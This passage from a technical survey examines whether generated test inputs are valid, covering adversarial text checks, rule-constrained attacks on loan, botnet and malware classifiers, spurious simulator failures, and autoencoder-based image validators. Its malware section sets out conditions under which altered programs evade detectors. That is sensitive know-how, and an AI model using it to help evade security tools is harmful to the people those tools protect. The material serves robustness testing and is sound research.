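The check nearly halves Jev's rate and reduces AutoTrust's by about three-quarters. It also changes how the models rank. Bosun seems the most robust before the check and the second least robust after it.

One of the largest reductions was on NevIR, a search task that tests whether models understand negation. In its multiple-choice version, Jev's rate fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. That makes sense if many of the edits added, removed or obscured a "not", which can change the correct answer. The check made less difference for images altered by at most 8/255 per colour value, where it lowered the rate for one of the models that guided the attack from 77.7% to 62.8%.

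A failed check does not prove that an edit changed the label, because the edit may have fooled the checkers as well. Lan and colleagues' results show that this is possible, since many texts altered to fool Jev also fooled models that were not used in the search. Discarding texts that fail the check would remove some genuine failures, including the ones that affect the most models.

Checkers can also fail because the original question was too hard for them. One task is to predict whether a market price will rise or fall. Two checkers that guessed independently would both match the reference only a quarter of the time, even on unaltered questions. On this task, Jev's rate fell from 85.9% to 19.7%, and blaming the edits for most of that drop would be risky. Testers can measure this effect by giving the checkers the unaltered questions too.

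Passing the check also doesn't prove that the label is right. Both checkers may miss the edit, or repeat a memorized answer to a well-known exam question even though the question has changed. If the reference label is wrong, both may make the same error. To catch changes in meaning that the check missed, Lan and colleagues use another language model, GPT-5, to compare each altered text with the original before it enters their final test set. GPT-5 rejects the text if facts, quantities or conditions have changed, even when the label seems to be the same. People then make the final decision on each text. The percentages in the table predate this review.

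Language models can produce another kind of false failure by giving different answers to the same question. Under a metamorphic relation, this would count as a failure even if the transformation had no effect. Lan and colleagues therefore sent each unaltered question to Jev eight times. Its answers sometimes changed, but in every group of tasks the repeated questions produced fewer failures than the attacks did before the label check. Lan and colleagues also tried four ordinary paraphrases of each question, and these produced fewer failures than the attacks did after the check.

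## Validity rules for tables, programs and simulated scenarios

People can state many validity conditions as explicit rules for some kinds of input, though not for images. A banker knows how to calculate a loan's instalment from its amount, and a network engineer knows the largest packet a connection will carry. A computer can check every input a search produces against such rules.

### A loan record whose fields must agree

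Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, studied records from Lending Club, a loan company. Each record has 47 fields, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the borrower will repay. The researchers wrote rules of several kinds. An applicant cannot change the 19 fields that the company controls. Each field has a lowest and highest permitted value, and some fields take only whole numbers or values from a list. Ten further rules connect fields with one another. One of them fixes the monthly instalment I, given the amount A, the monthly interest rate R and the term T in months:

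I = A · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

In an invented example, an applicant asks to borrow $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, so the monthly instalment is $332.14. The network correctly predicts that this borrower will not repay. A gradient search treats the fields as independent numbers. It changes the term to 40 months and the instalment to $300, and the prediction becomes "will repay".

If the lender offers only 36- or 60-month loans, no applicant can have this record. The instalment is also wrong, because it would be $304.56 a month for a 40-month loan. The search has therefore reported a failure on an invalid input.

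### Penalty, repair and rejection

One remedy is to penalize rule-breaking during the search. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows the further the record is from obeying it. The table shows three such penalties for the altered loan.

| Rule | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is at most $40,000 | The excess over 40,000, or 0 if there is none | 0 |
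| The term is 36 or 60 months | The distance to the nearer permitted term | 4 |
| The instalment matches the formula | The difference between the two | 4.56 |

The search then looks for the record x′ that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, ω),

where L is the network's loss, as before, and the sum runs over all the rules ω. The total penalty here is 8.56, so the altered record beats the seed only if its loss is more than 8.56 higher. Adding dollars to months makes little sense, and the method assumes fields that all run from 0 to 1. A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, since a large enough gain in loss can outweigh it.

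Repair changes the record until it satisfies the rules. In the example, it could change the term to 36 months, the nearer permitted value, and recalculate the instalment as $332.14. The resulting record is valid but identical to the seed.

Simonetto and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they ran an ordinary gradient attack and then used a mathematical solver to find a nearby record that obeyed the rules. The solver found such a record for only 2.43% of the seeds in the loan dataset and for every seed in a network traffic dataset, but none of these records fooled the neural network on either dataset.

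Repair works better after every step, because the search can then continue from the repaired record. CAPGD, an attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), combines this repair with a penalty. After each step, it recalculates every field that a rule defines by a formula, such as the instalment.

The simplest remedy is to reject any final record that breaks a rule. Testers need this check even when they also use penalties or repairs, because a search can break a rule despite the penalty, and a repair may cover only some of the rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines an attack as the smallest possible change that fools the classifier while satisfying every rule.

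### Success rates before and after the rules

The 2021 study measured how often each attack fooled a classifier when the researchers ignored the rules, and how often it did so with a record that obeyed them. The classifiers were neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Besides loans, the data covered malware, phishing web addresses and traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

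The study compared attacks that ignore the rules with two that use them. C-PGD is a gradient attack with a penalty for breaking the rules. MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search that tries to fool the classifier, stay close to the seed and reduce the total penalty to zero. It starts with copies of the seed, which already satisfies the rules.

| Classifier | Attack | Success, ignoring rules | Success, obeying rules |
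|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | Ordinary gradient attack | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans, neural network | C-PGD | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans, neural network | MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnets, neural network | Ordinary gradient attack | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets, neural network | C-PGD | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnets, neural network | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, random forest | Older attack, ignores rules | 51.99% | 0% |
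| Malware, random forest | MoEvA2 | 100% | 39.30% |
| Phishing, random forest | Older attack, ignores rules | 11.25% | 8.50% |
| Phishing, random forest | MoEvA2 | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The ordinary gradient attack reported failures for about 890 of 4,000 loans and for all 389 samples of botnet traffic, and every one of these reports was false. The two networks were still vulnerable, since MoEvA2 found valid records that fooled them from nearly every seed. Rejecting invalid records removes false failures, but it does not find the genuine ones that a weak search missed.

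The results for the 2024 attacks, reported as robust accuracy, show the same thing. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid result as a correct classification, so a search that keeps producing invalid inputs makes the network look robust. The table shows one network for each of four datasets, including intensive-care records used to predict whether a patient will survive. CPGD is their name for the older C-PGD. CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs the slower evolutionary search on the seeds where CAPGD fails.

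| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |

The loan network seems completely robust against CPGD, yet CAA finds a valid failure for every loan the network had classified correctly. CAA can also miss failures if it stops too early. On the botnet data, an RLN network's accuracy was 94.0% when CAA's evolutionary part ran for 100 rounds and 0% when it ran for 1,000.

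*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to evaluate more than 200 models on five datasets. Among models with ordinary training, it found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the validity rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. A model chosen for its robustness to the first kind of attack could therefore be weak against the second.

They also describe all their malware networks as completely robust because accuracy under attack stayed between 92% and 99%. That conclusion seems too strong, since the malware records have 24,222 fields, the evolutionary search ran for only 100 rounds, and the botnet result shows how much difference a longer search can make. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has since applied CAPGD and CAA to newer tabular models, so these search limits matter beyond the original networks.

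*TabularBench* assumes that a monitoring system rejects any input that breaks the rules before the classifier's answer has any effect. A security tester should check that the real system does this. If it accepts a loan with an impossible instalment, an attacker can submit one, and a wrong answer on it may be a genuine security failure.

Obeying the rules also does not determine the correct label. A borrower who would default on a 36-month loan might well repay over 60 months at $222.44 a month. If the classifier changes its prediction, it may be right, and nobody can check because the lender never made the altered loan. The intensive-care data has the same problem, since a patient with better test results may really be more likely to survive. The success rates for these two datasets therefore count valid inputs on which the prediction changed, some of which may not be genuine failures.

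### From a list of features back to a program

The correct label is easier to determine for malware, because a modified program that does the same damage is still malware. The harder problem is showing that an adversarial input corresponds to a real program.

A malware detector usually converts a program into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The features might include the functions that the program imports, the sizes of its sections and how often each byte value occurs. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, distinguishes attacks in this feature space from attacks in the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. Computing a program's features is easy, but an attacker who changes the features directly must then find a program that has them.

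One rule in Simonetto and colleagues' malware dataset requires the stated total number of imported functions to be at least as large as the number of individual imports marked as present. A search for adversarial inputs can satisfy this rule by marking one more import in a file's feature vector and raising the total by one. But a real import also adds a name to the file, which changes its size and byte frequencies. If the vector leaves those values unchanged, it may describe no possible file, even though it breaks none of the written rules.

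Another vector might correspond only to a harmless program. For example, a search could remove the import that the malware uses to encrypt its victim's files. The remaining features may be consistent, but a program without that import can no longer encrypt the files, so labeling it benign would be correct.

MoEvA2 relies on seven relationships between fields and a list of 88 fields that the attacker cannot change, rather than rebuilding programs. Its 39.30% success rate on malware is therefore the share of seeds for which it found a vector that obeys these rules. The share for which an attacker could build working malware may be much lower.

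Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for an attack on real objects such as programs:

- Available transformations. The attacker must be able to make the change to the program itself. Someone who has only the finished file can usually add code more easily than remove code on which the rest depends.
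- Preserved behaviour. The altered program must still do what the attacker wants.
- Plausibility. The program should look believable to a person who inspects it. A small calculator with thousands of unrelated functions would arouse suspicion.
- Survival of preprocessing. The change must still be there when the classifier receives its input. If the detector first strips out code that can never run, hiding harmless code there achieves nothing.

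In a test, the first two conditions establish that the input can exist and that "malware" is still the right answer. Plausibility matters only if the specification includes a human inspector. The last condition requires testing the whole system, because a classifier tested without its usual preprocessing may fail on inputs it would never receive.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Testers can run both and compare what they do, but a few runs may miss a difference. Alternatively, they can allow only changes that preserve behaviour by design. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) does this for Windows malware, and its search adjusts the settings of those changes instead of the features. Unlike the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, it therefore does not need to separately track each change's side effects on other features.

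These conditions are demanding, but attackers can meet them. Pierazzi and colleagues report that their attack took less than two minutes on average to turn a malicious program into a variant that evaded a hardened classifier.

### Tests that break a system's assumptions

A test of a simulated aircraft or computer network can be unfair even when every input value is within its permitted range. For example, suppose an autopilot must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. If the test holds the aircraft's nose down the whole time, the aircraft will not climb, however good the autopilot is. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call this a spurious failure, meaning a failure that occurs because the test breaks an assumption about the system's intended environment.

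Engineers often don't know all these assumptions in advance. Jodat and colleagues try to recover them from test results. Their method learns short rules that say which tests fail, and people then decide whether each rule describes an unfair test or a fault. It works in five steps:

1. The tester defines a score for each requirement. Zero or more is a pass, less than zero is a failure, and the distance from zero shows how clear the result is.
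2. The method runs an initial set of tests, partly random and partly chosen so that passes and failures are better balanced.
3. It trains seven types of model to predict the score of a new test without running it, and uses whichever currently has the smallest error.
4. It runs a new test only if the prediction is too close to call. If the typical error is 2, a predicted score of 8 means a pass, because the true score is probably between 6 and 10. A predicted score of −1 could be a pass or a failure, so the method runs the test and retrains the models.
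5. A rule learner turns all the results into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the test fails".

Predicting most of the scores saves a lot of time, because one run of the network system takes about four and a half minutes and one run of the autopilot takes about half a minute.

Jodat and colleagues evaluated the method on 16 requirements. Three belonged to the autopilot, one to a system that allocates internet bandwidth, and twelve to four smaller control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. They checked the learned models on fresh random tests.

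| Average over 16 requirements | Learned with the prediction models | Learned from random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | – |
| Precision | 72% | 57% |
| Recall | 88% | 83% |

These figures measure how well the models predict that a test will fail, whatever the cause, so a precision of 72% does not mean that 72% of the failures were spurious.

To find spurious failures, the researchers kept only rules that had held for every matching test in the data, and had people review them. One autopilot rule predicted failure if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot's controls pointed the nose steeply down and the throttle was almost closed. According to the aircraft's handbook, a pilot must raise the nose and open the throttle to climb, so these failures are spurious. The researchers confirmed 47 of the 56 autopilot rules this way but could not decide whether the other nine described spurious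 failures or real faults.

An engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules for the bandwidth system. Six involved loads close to known limits. The seventh predicted failure if three of the eight traffic classes together used more than 75% of their combined maximum. The engineer had not known this limit and said he could not have worked out the rule from his existing tests. An inspection of the source code then confirmed that these three classes have higher priority than the others.

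The review is essential because a reproducible fault can also make every test in a region fail, and the learner would describe it with the same kind of rule. The handbook is good evidence because it is independent of the autopilot's code. The bandwidth system's code is weaker evidence because it can show why the limit exists but not whether it is acceptable. If the specification promised good calls at 80% of the combined maximum, the seventh rule would describe a genuine failure.

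Even a confirmed spurious failure can be useful. Jodat and colleagues suggest using the nose-down rule to build a safeguard against pilot error. The same input would be valid in a test of that safeguard.

### Crashes that another decision would have prevented

In a driving simulator, the search often controls the other road users, so it can make a crash inevitable. If a lorry swerves across the road a few metres ahead, the car under test will hit it whatever its software does. One remedy is to count a crash only if some other driving decision would have prevented it. This assumes that the simulator gives the same result on a rerun.

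*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) alters existing driving scenarios to make danger more likely, then looks for safe paths the car could have taken. The results suggest that an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90% of the crashes by acting about two seconds beforehand. But a crash that only an ideal system could prevent may not be a failure under the specification.

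*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It examines the last two seconds before the collision and calls the crash avoidable if, at any moment it samples, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5,

where v is the speed in metres per second, 6.5 is the assumed maximum braking in metres per second squared, and 1.5 is a safety margin.

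Suppose a car drives at a steady speed into a stationary lorry, with no room to swerve. At 50 km/h, it is 27.8 metres away two seconds before the crash and needs 16.3 metres to stop, so the crash counts as avoidable. At 100 km/h, it is 55.6 metres away and needs 60.9 metres, so the crash counts as unavoidable, even if the lorry had been visible for ten seconds. In this situation, the rule would discard every crash above about 91 km/h, including those caused by driving too fast.

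The rule can also be too generous, because it counts five metres of free space at the side even a tenth of a second before impact, when no car could use it. *Teach-to-Crash* acknowledges that the rule does not calculate which positions the car could reach, and treats the result only as "weak evidence" of a weakness that developers could correct.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

The two-second limit is too strict because it rejects some genuine failures. Running the rules on real data can expose this kind of mistake. Every real record should pass, so a rejected one means either the rule or the record is wrong. An exact version of the instalment rule would fail this check at once, since the formula gives $332.1431 and the lender charges $332.14. Allowing a difference of one cent solves this.

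Some over-strict rules are harder to notice because all the training records pass them. Simonetto and colleagues took the range of each loan field from the lowest and highest values in the training data, so an applicant with a higher income than anyone in that data would count as invalid. A wrong prediction for that applicant is the sort of failure a reliability test should find.

Unnecessary rules can also hide failures. As a defence, Simonetto and colleagues added artificial fields to the data, each showing whether exactly one of two real fields was above its average. An attack had to keep these fields consistent with the real ones. MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan data and from 100% to 0% on the botnet traffic. The researchers had also retrained the networks with the extra fields, so the rules may not explain the whole drop. The defence is legitimate if the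 deployed system computes these fields. But if a tester imposes a rule that the system does not enforce and real inputs need not obey, the system will look safer than it is because fewer attacks will succeed.

Incomplete rules let impossible records through. For example, a generated loan record might describe a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job, and pass because each value is within its range and no rule connects the two. Checking the rules against real data cannot reveal the missing rule, because real records already obey it. The best way to find such gaps is to show experts a random sample of the reported failures that passed all the rules. The experts can turn each impossible record into a new rule, and the tester can then repeat the search. If the experts can recognise impossible records but cannot express the problem as a rule, the tester may need a validator that learns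 from examples.

### Training on invalid attacks

Invalid inputs are useless for counting failures, but training on them may still help prevent failures. Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and invalid inputs are often much easier to make than valid ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. They found that invalid, or "unrealistic", examples can protect a model against realistic attacks, but only under certain conditions.

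Simonetto and colleagues found similar variation in their 2024 experiments. They trained networks on examples from an ordinary gradient attack, which does not enforce the validity rules, so many of the examples were probably invalid. They then attacked the networks with CAA, which counts only valid records.

| Data and network | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
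|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Botnets, VIME | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| Loans, VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Intensive care, VIME | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| Loans, STG | 53.6% | 12.1% |

The training probably succeeded in some cases because valid and invalid attacks sometimes exploit the same weakness. If a network relies too heavily on the instalment, training on impossible instalments may correct this. The training helps less if valid attacks change other fields. The STG network got worse for a different reason. After the training, it recognised only 15.6% of the risky loans even without an attack, down from 66.4%.

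Valid training examples can differ in how much they improve a network's robustness. In the 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues trained the loan network on valid examples from two attacks, using the same number from each, generated from the same seeds. Training on C-PGD examples reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 97.48% to 94.90%, while training on MoEvA2 examples reduced it to 85.20%. A developer choosing between the two kinds of example should therefore compare the resulting networks under a strong attack that obeys the validity rules.

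## Filtering out inputs unlike the training data

Nobody has written rules that separate a readable house number from a meaningless array of pixels, so testers of image classifiers often use validators that learn what the system's training data looks like. These validators reject any input that differs too much from that data. Testers then treat unfamiliarity as a sign that an input is invalid, but unfamiliar inputs can be valid, as with DeepJanus's plain black-and-white house numbers.

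### Why a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image

Most of these validators use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a mean and a variance for each number in a short code. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn at random using those means and variances. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a penalty that grows as the codes stray from a standard bell curve.

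The simplest reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂,

r = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where n is the number of values in the image, or 3,072 for a house number.

The code is too short to record every pixel, so the encoder has to use it for whatever varies most among the training images. For handwritten digits, that includes the shape and slant of the strokes. The background is always black, so the decoder can reproduce it without information from the code. Suppose a search shifts every pixel of a digit by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder returns the clean digit, the reconstruction error is 0.04, even though a person can still read the altered image easily.

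### Two ways to set the cut-off

The error only ranks images from familiar to unfamiliar, so the tester also needs a cut-off. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, choose one with the help of an anomaly set, a collection of images that are certainly invalid for the task. Their method, known as DAIV, works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the classifier's own training data. The decoder gives a mean and a spread for each pixel, so the method can calculate how probable the original image is under its reconstruction. A high score means a familiar image.
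2. Choose an anomaly set with the same image size but different categories. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used small pictures of clothing. For house numbers, they used CIFAR-10.
3. Score the test images from both sets.
4. Try many cut-offs and keep the one with the highest F-measure.
5. Reject any generated image that scores below it.

The F-measure combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of rejected images that come from the anomaly set, and recall is the share of the anomaly set that the cut-off rejects. In an invented example, five house numbers score 9, 8, 8, 7 and 5, and five photographs from the anomaly set score 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

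| Reject scores below | House numbers rejected | Photographs rejected | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 71% | 100% | 0.83 |

DAIV would choose 7. On the real data, the chosen cut-offs wrongly rejected 0.3% of handwritten digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. For house numbers, they wrongly rejected 2.4% and accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. These error rates are low, but telling a digit from a pair of trousers is much easier than telling a readable digit from a ruined one, and the calibration uses no generated images.

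SelfOracle does not need an anomaly set. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed it to warn a self-driving car of unfamiliar conditions a few seconds before it crashes or leaves the road. It sets the cut-off from normal data alone:

1. Train the autoencoder on normal images and record the reconstruction error r of each one.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a curve for quantities that are never negative and have a long tail of high values. Its density is

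   f(r) = βᵅ rᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βr) / Γ(α),

   where α controls the shape, β controls the scale, and Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. The sum of many squared, roughly bell-shaped pixel errors approximately follows such a curve.
3. Choose the α and β under which the recorded errors are most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, the share of normal images that the validator may reject.
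5. Set the cut-off θ so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it, and reject any image whose error reaches θ.

In one example from Stocco and colleagues, the fitted values are α = 15 and β = 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038. The cut-off is then about 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1%, and 0.086 for 0.01%.

The fitted curve predicted the false-alarm rate reasonably well in their driving simulator. For one driving network, target rates of 5% and 1% produced false alarms in 4.2% and 0.3% of the normal stretches of driving. But the false-alarm rate covers only normal images, so a tester can't use it to estimate how many invalid images will pass the filter.

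SelfOracle was also built for a different purpose than input validation. It warns that a driving network may drive badly in unfamiliar conditions, which in the simulator were darkness, rain, snow and fog. A picture of a wet road at night is still a valid input for a driving system, so a tester who used the same warning to discard test images would miss some of the failures that matter most.

### Invalid tests and coverage scores

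Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check tests that three generators produced for eight networks, four for handwritten digits and four for house numbers. On average, DAIV classified 42% of the tests as invalid, but the rate depended heavily on how the generator changed the image. DAIV rejected more than 90% of the handwritten digits that DeepXplore partly covered with random pixels, but less than 1% of those in which DeepXplore brightened random squares. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic, a tool that adapts a method for making ordinary programs follow chosen execution paths.

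Many of these tools try to maximise coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the network. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test. In ordinary software, an invalid input usually runs only the code that checks inputs and reports errors. A neural network has no separate part for this, so an invalid image activates many of the same neurons as a valid one and also raises coverage.

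One of the networks has 52 neurons. The first 100 DeepXplore images that DAIV accepted activated 36 of them, or 69.2%, and the first 100 it rejected activated 35. Together the two sets activated 42, raising coverage to 80.8%. A tester who looked only at this total would be counting six neurons that only the rejected images had activated.

Dola and colleagues made 96 such comparisons, across all the networks, tools and four coverage measures. In 72% of them, the rejected tests scored at least as high as the accepted ones. DeepConcolic inflates this figure because it supplies a third of the comparisons and had no accepted tests. For the other two tools, the published results give about 59%, including a few ties at zero.

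"Invalid" here means only that DAIV rejected the image, since nobody asked people to read it. A second validator, based on a different generative model, PixelCNN++, often disagreed with DAIV. It rejected every handwritten digit that DLFuzz had altered, whereas DAIV rejected 36% to 46% for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. People in a later study found practically all of DLFuzz's altered digits readable. The 42% therefore probably overestimates the share of meaningless tests, and some of the extra coverage may come from images that a classifier should handle.

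Coverage and familiarity also conflict in newer tools. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) alters correctly classified images with effects such as fog, blur and brightness, and sets no strict limit on how far an altered image can be from the original. It counts an altered image as a "corner case" whenever the network misclassifies it. Four of its seven coverage measures reward images whose internal representation in the network lies farther from the training data. A validator that rejects unfamiliar images would tend to discard the images this search is designed to find.

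### How often the validators agree with people

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with human judgement on images from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad alters the latent code of a generated picture, and DeepJanus alters a vector drawing of a digit. Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative network's early layers, which control high-level features of the picture.

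Each tool produced 100 handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 house numbers (SVHN) and 20 ImageNet pictures, except that DeepJanus produced no ImageNet pictures because it cannot draw the objects in them. The seeds were images of the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and of pizza for ImageNet. The researchers set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%. For ImageNet, they used photographs of celebrities as DAIV's anomaly set.

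The researchers recruited 220 people online and showed each image to two of them. For the digits, each person could choose any of the ten classes or answer that the image showed no digit. For ImageNet, each person could choose "pizza", the network's answer, another real object or no real object. The researchers discarded images on which the two people disagreed about validity.

The first two columns of figures below cover all the images, and the last three cover only those on which the two people agreed.

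| Dataset and generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | The two people agree | People accept | DAIV matches people | SelfOracle matches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 93% | 81% | 11% | 16% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 99% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
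| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 68% | 77% | 46% | 75% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 73% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 74% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 75% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 76% | 61% | 39% | 38% |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
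| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two SelfOracle figures for DLFuzz's handwritten digits cannot both be right, because if SelfOracle matched human judgments perfectly, it would accept at least 99% of the digits.

Averaged over the three datasets, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people's judgments 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

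Adding up the counts for the 914 images on which the two people agreed shows how little the filters achieved:

| | No filter | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images kept, out of 819 | 819 | 603 | 712 |
| Invalid images kept, out of 95 | 95 | 55 | 66 |
| Share of kept images that are valid | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.5% |

DAIV discarded about a quarter of the valid images, and SelfOracle about an eighth, to raise the share of valid images by two percentage points. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections came from DeepJanus's house numbers, where it rejected 75 of 76 images. It caught none of the other 65 invalid images. These five generators make few meaningless images, so a filter has little to remove, but the filters still missed nearly all of them.

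The worst result was for DeepXplore's handwritten digits. Of the 93 that people agreed on, SelfOracle correctly accepted 15, wrongly accepted 18 and wrongly rejected 60, so it matched people on 16%. The wrong rejections are easy to explain, since DeepXplore changes background pixels, which are plain black in every training image. The wrong acceptances may include digits that DeepXplore had darkened until they disappeared, since an almost black image is easy to reconstruct when most of every training image is black.

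A different cut-off would not have solved this. All 18 invalid images had lower reconstruction errors than the 60 valid images that SelfOracle rejected, so any cut-off that rejected even one of the 18 would also have rejected all 60. The best setting for these images was to accept everything, which would have matched people's judgments 81% of the time.

DAIV's and SelfOracle's results differed most on DeepXplore's house-number images. SelfOracle accepted 99% of them because it rejects only images with larger errors than practically all the training data. DAIV rejected about half because it scored them as closer to its anomaly set, CIFAR-10. Among the images whose validity people agreed on, DAIV rejected 10 of the 16 invalid ones but also 31 of the 52 valid ones.

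### Why a familiar image can be meaningless

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image from every generator, including Sinvad's patchworks of texture and colour. The two people who judged 20 of Sinvad's images agreed on only 10, and accepted 6 of those (60%).

Riccio and Tonella blame the variety of the training data. An autoencoder trained on more than a million different photographs learns to reproduce so many edges, textures and colours that it can reconstruct almost any picture, even a meaningless patchwork. The autoencoder also reconstructed many of the celebrity photographs well, so no cut-off cleanly separated the scores of DAIV's normal and anomaly sets.

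A related problem is that models that calculate how probable an image is can give higher probabilities to images unlike their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a more probable image. Over an image's 3,072 colour values, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so the model rated a typical house number as vastly more probable than a typical CIFAR-10 image.

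The same happened with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Glow trained on images of clothing also gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect does not always hold when the datasets are swapped, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher probabilities to CIFAR-10 images.

A biased coin gives some intuition for this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet in practice nobody will ever see it, because there are so many more mixed sequences. Similarly, a plain image can have a higher probability density than the varied images in a model's training data without resembling any of them.

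Nalisnick and colleagues show that, for a simplified version of Glow, the average and spread of the pixel values in the two datasets can account for the difference. They suggest that these kinds of models may capture such low-level statistics better than they capture an image's content.

Dola and colleagues knew of this result and chose their datasets accordingly. CIFAR-10 can serve as the anomaly set for an autoencoder trained on house numbers. But if a tester has a CIFAR-10 classifier and uses house numbers as anomalies, the anomalies might score higher than the normal images.

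### A valid image with a different label

Even a perfect validator of this kind would not check the reference label. DAIV and SelfOracle receive the altered image without its seed or the seed's label, so they can only assess whether it looks like a house number. If the search has turned a 5 into a clear 1, the validator should accept the image, even though its reference label is still 5.

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this matters. The table shows the share of valid images in which people still saw the seed's class.

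| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | – |

On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad is the clearest example. Both validators accepted all its house numbers and people found 90% of them valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. A tester who relied on either filter would have compared the network's answers with the wrong label most of the time.

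The generators may not have caused all of this. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet people did not recognise half of its valid house numbers as a 5. House-number photographs are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might have misread some of the seeds too. A tester can separate the two effects by asking people to label the unaltered seeds as well.

### Asking a person about the uncertain cases

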